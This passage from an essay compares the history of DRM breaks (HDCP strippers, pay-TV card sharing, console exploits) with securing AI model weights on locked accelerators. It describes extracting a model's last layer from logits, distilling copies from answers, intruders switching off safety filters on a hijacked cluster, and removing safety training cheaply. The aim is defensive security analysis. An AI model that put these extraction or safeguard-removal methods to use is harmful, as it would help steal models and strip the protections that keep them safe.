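The difference between stripping and converting mattered more in law than in practice, because converted video is still encrypted, but with an older version of HDCP whose master key had been public since 2010. No court ruled on the difference, because the parties reached a confidential settlement, according to HDFury's *From the Bottom to the Top*. TorrentFreak's *4K Content Protection Stripper Must Pay 5 Million in Damages* (2016) says LegendSky "successfully argued" its case, but a settlement doesn't show that the argument succeeded. It also reports that another seller, Ace Deal, admitted selling 2,078 strippers and agreed to pay $5.25 million, or about $2,500 per device.

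Converters were also ordinary retail products. In *Monoprice Blackbird 4K Pro HDCP Converter*, Verbeure (2023) describes opening one and finding a Silicon Image conversion chip, a microcontroller and a few supporting parts. Verbeure wondered whether it complied with the rules by handling only the less restricted content that HDCP 2 lets older screens show.

A converter with licensed keys is an approved device whose output someone may copy. A converter with keys generated from the leaked master key relies on key theft. Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices* presumed that the products in an earlier lawsuit were of this second kind. The player sends its video to either kind. In some designs for locked weights, a TEE on the main processor also acts as a repeater, decrypting the weights and encrypting them again for the accelerator. The approved program in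 that TEE has to verify the accelerator before sending anything, or an attacker could connect a device that keeps a copy.

### One pay-TV card for many viewers

Pay-TV pirates found a way to use a genuine card without extracting its secrets. The card supplies control words that unscramble the picture, and these are the same for every subscriber watching a channel. Pirates could therefore post them for use with recordings or share them live. In live sharing, the owner of one genuine card would send its control words by wire or radio to people who had decoders but no cards. The slide set *Attacks on Pay-TV* describes live sharing as an old proposal that nobody had implemented.

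The internet made control-word sharing practical. In one 1990s system, a control word was 60 bits long and changed about twice a second, so a viewer needed only 120 bits per second. Ignoring overhead, a home connection that could send one megabit per second could have supplied control words to more than 8,000 viewers, though it could hardly have sent the video to one of them. Farncombe, a consultancy, warned that the spread of fast, always-on home internet was making control-word sharing a greater risk.

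Control words are content keys, so some key material leaks. But each one soon expires, and the viewers never learn the card's own secret, so they depend on its owner to keep sending control words. A broadcaster could cut off all these viewers at once by disabling the shared card, but that card was hard to find because every genuine card produced the same control words. The websites that supplied AACS title keys on request worked similarly, except that their operators needed stolen device keys.

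Many pay-TV systems therefore gave each card and set-top box a shared pairing key. The card encrypts the control words with it, so other boxes can't use them. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) reports that pirates got around this too and obtained the unencrypted control words. Rambus recommended putting stronger security hardware in the boxes' chips. It sells such hardware, but its diagnosis is still plausible because a box has to decrypt each control word before using it.

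An AI key server that encrypts the weights key for one particular accelerator works much like a card with a pairing key. The server's reply is useless to any other machine, but a dishonest operator can still forward other people's questions to the accelerator and send back its answers.

### What a model has to output

The biggest advantage locked weights have over protected films is that an approved accelerator never has to output the protected file. A film player must output the whole film for someone to watch it, but a person who asks a model a question needs only the answer, perhaps a few thousand bytes of text that the accelerator computes from two terabytes of weights.

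Software companies have exploited the same difference for decades. Some sold their programs with a dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer. The simplest dongles only confirmed that they were present, and hobbyists removed the check from the program. The best ones performed an essential part of the program's computation, so the program stopped working if someone removed the calls to them. Online services go further by keeping most or all of the program on the company's servers. *Copyright and DRM* cites Anderson's 2008 suggestion that this might be the ultimate copy protection, because customers can't buy the software, keep an old version or use it offline. Much of the software industry has since moved to this model.

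The protection fails if the weights can leave by another route. An accelerator exchanges data with its host and with other accelerators, and engineers need ways to diagnose faults. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) lists memory transfers, links between chips and debugging tools among the routes a designer has to control. Keeping the weights from leaving by these routes is difficult, but it doesn't conflict with the accelerator's purpose, whereas a film player has to output the film to be useful.

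### When intruders control an approved cluster

Suppose an unauthorized group takes over the computers that run an approved cluster, perhaps with a stolen administrator account. The accelerators are genuine and run the approved loader, so the key server still releases the weights key. The group never learns the key or sees the weights, but it can ask the model anything and read the answers. It can also switch off any safety filter that runs outside the protected program.

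Das's paper describes a similar gap. Attestation shows that a machine was in the expected state when a job began, but not whether the person receiving a particular output is entitled to it. The paper is an independent inventor's draft proposal for the body that develops internet standards, and it may change or lapse, but this point follows directly from what attestation measures.

A developer can narrow the gap by having the protected program answer only requests signed by the developer's customer service system. If the intruders removed this check, the program's measurements would change and the key server would refuse the altered program. They would have to take over the customer service system as well, or steal its signing key. This is a stronger defense than checking requests on the host computer, which the intruders already control.

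Even without that defense, the group is worse off than a thief who has the weights, because it can't move the model to its own machines, add capacity or keep using the model after the developer regains control of the cluster. Refusing the next key request may not stop the group, since accelerators that have already loaded the weights can keep running them. An expiring key solves this problem and would also suit models on a customer's premises. With a one-day limit, the developer could end the intrusion within a day of discovering it, although the group might get all the answers it wanted in that time.

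### Calculating weights from answers

Someone who can query a model may try to reconstruct it by choosing questions whose answers reveal information about its weights. This is called query-based extraction. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another. If it outputs 5 for an input of 0 and 8 for an input of 1, it must multiply by 3 and add 5. A model of the same type with a thousand inputs has 1,001 secret numbers, and an attacker can find them all with 1,001 well-chosen questions.

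A language model is much harder to solve because it has many layers, and the steps between them are not simple multiplication and addition. The exception is the last layer, which computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word from a much shorter list of internal numbers. For example, if there were three words and two internal numbers, a and b, the scores might be a, b and a + b. An observer who sees the scores (2, 3, 5), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 6, 7) can work out that the third score is always the sum of the first two, which is a fact about the last layer's weights.

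With enough complete lists of scores, an attacker can use the same reasoning to work out how many internal numbers there are and most of the layer's structure. But if a model with a trillion weights has 10,000 internal numbers and 100,000 possible words, its last layer contains only a billion weights, or 0.1 percent of the total. An attacker who sees only the chosen words has a harder task, so developers can hinder this type of extraction by withholding the scores, which most users don't need.

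Das includes logits and the internal numbers among the information that makes a model easier to reconstruct or imitate. The draft proposes that protected hardware count each release of such information and refuse further releases once the total reaches a limit. The count has to survive a restart. If an attacker kept restoring a saved copy of the machine from when the count was 20, he would never reach a limit of 100.

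### Copies trained on answers

With distillation, an attacker doesn't need to calculate any weights. They collect many questions and the model's answers, then train another model to answer the same way. Das acknowledges in the draft that the scheme doesn't prevent this, since anyone allowed to collect ordinary answers can still train a model on them. This is true even if the logits are hidden and the key is protected.

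A distilled copy has different weights from the original and may have a different size and design. It imitates the original best on questions like those in the copy's training data and may do badly on others. A recorder can capture every frame of a film in one showing, but an attacker can't collect a model's answers to every possible question. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, and even though most are nonsense, there are far too many sensible ones to ask. The attacker also has to pay for the answers and for training the copy, whereas a thief with the weights can immediately run the original or continue its training.

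The copy shares the most troublesome property of stolen weights, which is that the original developer cannot control how it is used. Its maker can read its weights, run it on any suitable accelerator and give it to others, and the developer has no key to revoke. If the copy is good enough for its maker's purpose, it may do as much harm as the original.

Developers can limit how much each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but a distiller who controlled an approved cluster could avoid those limits. As an invented example, suppose a cluster has 100 accelerators, each producing 1,000 words a second. In 30 days it would produce about 260 billion words. Collecting that many in the same time through ordinary accounts, each limited to a million words a day, would take more than 8,600 accounts. A developer that suspects someone has taken control of a cluster therefore has to consider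 how much output they have already collected, even if the weights never left the accelerators.

### How much a safe key protects

A key that stays secret protects the exact weights from anyone who has only the encrypted file. If the decrypted weights also never leave the accelerators, an intruder can run the model only on those machines, which the developer may be able to switch off. Neither protection controls who queries the model or what people do with its outputs.

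How much a safe key helps depends on what the attacker wants. A government that wants to run the model for years, or retrain it to remove its refusals, needs the weights, so a safe key is a serious obstacle. A competitor might be satisfied with a distilled copy that handles its customers' most common tasks. A criminal group looking for flaws in one company's software might need only a few days of running the model on somebody else's cluster. Access controls and monitoring matter more against that group than encrypting the weights.

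## Differences in attackers, numbers and required lifetime

The argument that DRM always gets broken depends on an attacker who controls an approved device, needs only one success, and has the time and motive to get it. Films met these conditions because anyone could buy a player, one decrypted copy could supply everyone else, and hobbyists were willing to spend months on the problem. With model weights, the developer chooses where the devices are kept, and the most capable attackers want the model for themselves.

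### Break once, run everywhere

In 2002, Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why one successful attack was enough for pirates. They used "darknet" to mean the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from copied CDs to file-sharing programs. They assumed that some users will always get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. If one customer in a million removes the encryption from a film, the rest can get copies from that customer without breaking the encryption themselves.

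Biddle and colleagues also described class breaks, which they called "break-once, break everywhere". A similar phrase, "break-once-run-everywhere", appears in a patent abstract on PatentAlert about hiding many watermarks in software. Such phrases can mean either that the same attack works on other devices, as when a single flaw opened every Switch then on sale, or that the decrypted content spreads, so nobody else needs the attack.

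Separate device keys only help stop an attack from spreading to other devices. An attacker who extracts one accelerator's key can't use it on another, but he has no reason to attack another because it runs the same model.

The largest models complicate this slightly because they don't fit into one accelerator's memory. Suppose a two-terabyte model is spread over twenty accelerators, each holding 100 gigabytes. An attacker who reads one accelerator's memory gets a twentieth of the weights, which isn't enough to run the model. If he gets the data key instead, and that key encrypts the whole file, he can decrypt everything. The developer could encrypt each twentieth under its own key and send each accelerator only the key it needs. At a month of laboratory work per chip, the theft would then take twenty months instead of one. A flaw common to all the chips would remove most of that delay.

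Stolen weights also spread less easily than stolen songs. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a darknet needs people to have equipment that can use what they download. Every PC could play a song, but a frontier model needs a server full of accelerators. But AI hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). At that rate, a $500,000 server would cost about $84,000 in five years. The model-sharing site Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, already provides a distribution network.

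People who apply the darknet argument to AI can easily miss that it covers only "widely distributed" works. Biddle and colleagues meant works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. They explicitly set aside military and industrial secrets, which their owners don't usually distribute that way. Weights that stay in the developer's own buildings are much closer to an industrial secret than to a DVD. One extraction would still be enough, but the paper gives no reason to think somebody will inevitably manage it.

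### How many devices an attacker can reach

Suppose an attacker can reach N devices, and each has a probability p of yielding the weights during the period that matters. Each device then has a probability 1 − p of holding. If the devices are independent, the probability that all of them hold is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of a leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the results are:

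| Reachable devices | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

The value of p is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for any accelerator. The table shows that the more devices attackers can reach, the less likely each one must be to fail. To keep the chance of a leak at 1 percent with 100,000 reachable devices, the developer would need accelerators that each have only a one in ten million chance of failing.

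N counts the devices an attacker can reach, which may be far fewer than the developer owns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically train frontier models on large numbers of chips, sometimes more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s. A technician with access to one hall might have physical access to 2,000 of them, while an outsider who can't enter the building has physical access to none. An intruder who takes over the cluster's management software might reach all of them, but only with software attacks. Both N and p therefore depend on who is attacking and how.

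Renting accelerators raises N. *CloakLM* (2026) considers models that run on other companies' accelerators, where another customer, or a computer not involved in running the model, may be able to reach the accelerators' memory over a shared management network. Installing a model on customers' premises is worse because it also raises p. Suppose a developer has 100,000 guarded accelerators, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of failing, and 50 on customers' premises, each with a 1 percent chance. Together, the guarded accelerators have a 1 percent chance of a leak, while the 50 on customers' premises have about a 39 percent chance.

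Chips that the developer's key server rejects don't count toward N, but attackers can still practice on them. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, so a laboratory with access to them could ruin hundreds and still have thousands left.

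Readable copies of the weights outside the locked accelerators also matter, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break any lock. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects them to confine weights increasingly to data centers.

A developer can also build a facility that keeps N small. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes separate facilities just for running trained models, designed to withstand the most advanced state attackers. The design includes data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity and software that the operator can't freely change, so they are better suited to running a finished model than to research.

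### Why a shared flaw breaks the formula

The formula assumes that one accelerator's failure says nothing about the others, which isn't true of a class break.

We can include this possibility by adding a probability, q, that the attacker finds a class break. The chance of a leak is then q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ), as long as he can reach at least one device. If q is 5 percent, p is again one in 100,000, and the attacker can reach 10,000 devices, the chance of a leak is about 14 percent. If the developer cuts the number of reachable devices to 100, the chance falls to 5.1 percent, but further cuts make almost no difference until the attacker can't reach any devices.

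Dependence can also make the original formula too pessimistic. If each device's one-in-100,000 chance of failure came entirely from one shared flaw, either every device would fail or none would. The chance of a leak from 100,000 devices would be 0.001 percent instead of 63 percent. But a developer can't count on shared flaws being so rare, because attackers found them in the original Xbox, the Xbox 360, the first Xbox One and the Switch.

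Shared flaws also make p hard to estimate by testing. Suppose a security company attacks 100 accelerators for a year and breaks none of them. This would be some evidence that each is hard to break if each had to be broken independently. But if success depends on finding one flaw in their shared design, the company has made only one long attempt, and another team may notice what it missed.

### Hobbyists, pirates, insiders and states

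DRM's best-known attackers were hobbyists. *Copyright and DRM* describes people who removed the protection from software for sport and raced to put the cracked copies online after launch. Many of them had no need for the software. Commercial pirates had more money and a stronger motive, but they had to keep serving customers, which helped pay-TV companies find them.

The attackers that AI developers fear most are better equipped than the people who broke DRM. In their 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. According to *Security*, a system at the first level can withstand amateurs, the third level concerns cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and the fifth concerns a state that has made the system a priority target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), counts 38 distinct types of attack in the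 report. Only a few of the ways to steal a model involve breaking an accelerator's hardware protection.

| Attacker | Main advantage | What he usually wants | What may stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Plenty of spare time | A challenge, recognition or free use | Cost, or fear of a lawsuit |
| Commercial pirate | Money and staff | Something to sell repeatedly | Prosecution |
| Insider | Permission to be there | Money, revenge or a cause | Colleagues, logs and prison |
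| State | Laboratories, spies and years of patience | A model for its own use | Retaliation, if the victim finds out |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for RAND's fifth security level. It assumes attackers with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Commercial accelerators still fall short of its requirements, partly because their threat models, like those of Intel's and AMD's TEEs, exclude physical attacks.

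Ansari divides attackers into companies avoiding rules or costs, well-funded groups operating where the authorities leave them alone, and states. States have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits with a beam of ions or place tiny probes on its wires. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one. That limit helps protect a treaty on training, but it does less to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one model's weights. Ansari considers a supply-chain attack the more serious danger from states. A state that inserted a back door during design or manufacture would create a class break affecting an entire production run.

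Laboratory attacks are also becoming available to more people. Huang ruled out opening the original Xbox's chip because he would have needed an electron microscope. O'Gara and colleagues report that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that machine learning has helped defeat established defenses against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power consumption. Newer chips have smaller features under more layers of metal, which partly offsets this by making the right spot harder to find.

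With AI, the effort needed to find software flaws may fall even faster. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described language models' ability to attack computer systems as nascent. The reported use of Codex to jailbreak the Switch 2 may be an early sign of this change, and a group that once needed ten firmware specialists may soon need two. Manufacturers can use the same tools to check their code before they make a chip, but once the chip is made, any improvement in finding boot ROM errors favors the attacker.

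In some respects, a crowd of hobbyists is harder to defend against than strong attackers. DRM had to withstand thousands of people trying unrelated ideas, including some that no organization would have paid for, such as Huang's $50 circuit board. Few hobbyists will ever get near an accelerator that holds a frontier model, but a developer that sells locked models for use on ordinary PCs or phones would face both hobbyists and strong attackers.

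### Which attackers the law can deter

Film studios and software companies could sue people who copied their work. IBM decided in 1969 to rely on the law alone, because technical copy protection would burden customers and wouldn't stop clever thieves. *Copyright and DRM* explains that lawsuits worked well against large companies but cost too much to bring against individuals who owed a few dollars. Companies could defeat the license servers that controlled expensive programs, but doing so became unattractive after a few large firms were sued.

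File-sharing followed the same pattern. Copyright owners could shut down central music servers, and then Napster, because someone identifiable ran them. They had much less success suppressing the DeCSS code, which spread worldwide on websites and T-shirts. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to remove illegal copies from their own networks, since most companies try to obey the law.

Anyone who wants to run a stolen frontier model at scale needs a data center, so the law has more influence over public use of stolen weights than it had over pirated songs. A cloud provider that knowingly hosted the model could lose far more in court than it earned, and a company that sold access to the model would be easy to identify. A foreign government, however, can ignore copyright law, run the model in its own facilities and refuse to extradite anyone involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*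 (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely.

Insiders face the greatest legal risk, provided the developer can identify them. Small differences between the sites' copies of the weights, which Biddle and colleagues would call fingerprints, could help identify them. A thief with copies from several sites might remove the fingerprints by comparing or averaging the copies, but he can't be sure he has succeeded if he doesn't know how the developer marks its weights. That doubt might deter an employee who would face prison, but it won't deter an intelligence service that never intends to publish the model.

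### How long the lock has to last

Biddle and colleagues estimated that existing DRM systems typically held for months to years, although the content they protected was of little interest to pirates and was also available unprotected. Even a few months of protection can be valuable to a game publisher. Denuvo, which protects many PC games, doesn't have to last forever if most customers who badly want a game buy it soon after release.

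An agreement between governments needs a lock that lasts much longer than a game's. Suppose two countries agree to keep a dangerous model encrypted and run it only on accelerators that both can inspect. If the lock fails in the third year, neither country can recover the secrecy it relied on, whereas a publisher whose game is cracked after three months keeps the money it has already made.

Suppose a lock has a 10 percent chance of failing each year. It has about a 97 percent chance of surviving the first three months, but only a 59 percent chance of surviving a five-year agreement, and its chances would be lower if attackers improved. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. A five-year agreement that began then would end between ten and a half and thirteen years after the designers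 started work. The designers would have to anticipate attack tools that didn't yet exist, as Microsoft did fairly well with the Xbox One.

A developer that protects only its own model can replace its accelerators more often, but new accelerators don't protect an encrypted file that someone has already copied.

### When other models catch up

The commercial value of a secret model falls as competitors publish similar ones. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are on average less capable than closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The lag may be short. In April 2026, Ansari cited research that found Chinese models reaching competitive performance within months of leading American releases. Not all of those models are open, and they may be competitive on just a few benchmarks, so this gives only a rough idea of the lag.

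Suppose open models match a secret model nine months after its release. A thief who gets the weights after three months has a six-month advantage over people who wait for an open equivalent. If the lock holds for nine months, he gains little over what he could download for free. A lock that fails after a year may therefore have lasted long enough to protect the developer's business.

A model's dangerous capabilities can matter for longer than its commercial advantage. Companies pay for a model because it is better than the alternatives, but someone who wants help making a biological weapon only needs one that is good enough. A stolen model that can provide this help today can still provide it in five years. Keeping the model secret stops mattering once the same capability is available elsewhere or new defenses make it much less dangerous.

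Open models might take longer to match a particular dangerous capability than to match general performance. For instance, an open developer could deliberately leave the relevant material out of its training data, and its model might then write equally good software but give much worse advice about pathogens. A thief could also easily get around the original developer's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20.

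Some dangers fade with time. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in common software, its developer can use it to find the flaws first and give companies time to fix them. Keeping the weights secret for six months might then prevent most of the harm. A similar delay would help less against biological weapons if vaccines and detection systems took years to develop.

An agreement to limit AI development would make secrecy matter for longer. If governments prevent anyone from training a more capable model, no open model will overtake the secret one, and a thief's advantage won't expire on its own. Ansari points out that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability, so the agreement would also have to control smaller and smaller training runs.

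### Whether the famous breaks mislead

People who distrust the comparison with DRM can argue that its history consists mostly of failures because a broken console gets conference talks and news coverage, while a lock that works gets almost none. For example, a list of famous DRM systems would not include the stock-control software of a company where Anderson worked in 1981. Every few months the software displayed a fault number, and the customer had to phone for a password, which let the company check the license. A customer who understood the scheme could have defeated it easily, but it worked well because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk.

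The effect could be large. Suppose there are 100 schemes and attackers break 30 of them. If journalists cover 90 percent of the broken schemes and 10 percent of the others, readers learn of 27 failures and 7 successes. They will think 79 percent of schemes fail, when the true figure is 30 percent.

However, some schemes that seem intact have been broken without a public announcement. Ferguson never published his attack on HDCP, and a state that stole weights would have even better reasons to keep quiet. If attackers had secretly broken 20 of the 70 schemes that seem intact, the true failure rate would be 50 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

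Other schemes are intact only because nobody has broken them yet. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* says that Denuvo was once considered difficult or nearly impossible to crack. A new method then let pirates release major games on launch day again, although it takes more effort to use than many players will accept. Someone counting successful schemes a few years earlier would have included Denuvo and, until 2026, the Xbox One.

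Many of DRM's successes also came against people who weren't trying to break it. The potential attacker of Anderson's stock-control program was a clerk, and he concludes from experience with mass-market software that "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually" unless critical code runs somewhere they can't copy it. DRM's overall failure rate, even if anyone could measure it, would therefore be a poor forecast for frontier models. The relevant cases are those where a capable attacker badly wanted what the lock protected and could reach the device. DRM's record in these cases is poor, and selection bias doesn't explain most of it. But a developer can avoid this situation by keeping attackers away from its devices.

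### Whether an imperfect lock is worth having

A lock that stopped 99 attackers out of 100 would have been of little use to film studios, because the one who got through usually gave the film to everyone else. A state that steals model weights has good reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would give the model to its rivals and reveal the theft. A lock that keeps out criminals and terrorists can therefore remain valuable even after a government has defeated it, although a second thief might steal the government's copy.

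A partial lock can also force attackers to use slower or more conspicuous methods. O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. They distinguish attackers who are very afraid of discovery, those who will spend heavily but still want to avoid it, and those who don't care about being discovered. Making an attack easier to detect can deter the first two groups but not the third. *CloakLM* offers an extra layer for accelerators whose memory an attacker might be able to read. It scatters the weights across that memory, so a raw copy would contain them in the wrong order.

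Other experts also consider the effort worthwhile. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing for important parts of AI systems fourth in importance on its research agenda. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that AI developers have to involve chip manufacturers during architecture planning. If a developer waits for a perfect lock, the accelerators it buys in the meantime may have none.

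The best argument against imperfect locks is that people may trust them too much. Ansari warns that weak controls can create a false sense of security and delay better ones. A developer might also respond to a new lock by putting its model in riskier places. Suppose attackers can reach 500 of its accelerators, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the weights. The total risk is about 5 percent. If a lock makes each accelerator ten times safer, but the developer then feels confident enough to rent others and attackers can reach 20,000, the total risk rises to 18 percent.

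Biddle and colleagues also objected that strong DRM made legal copies less attractive than pirated ones. That objection doesn't carry over well to model weights, because someone who uses a model through a website never has to deal with the lock. The developer does, through slower repairs, fewer usable chips and occasional false alarms. Those burdens seem justified for a model that could do serious harm, as long as the developer doesn't treat the lock as a reason to relax its other protections.
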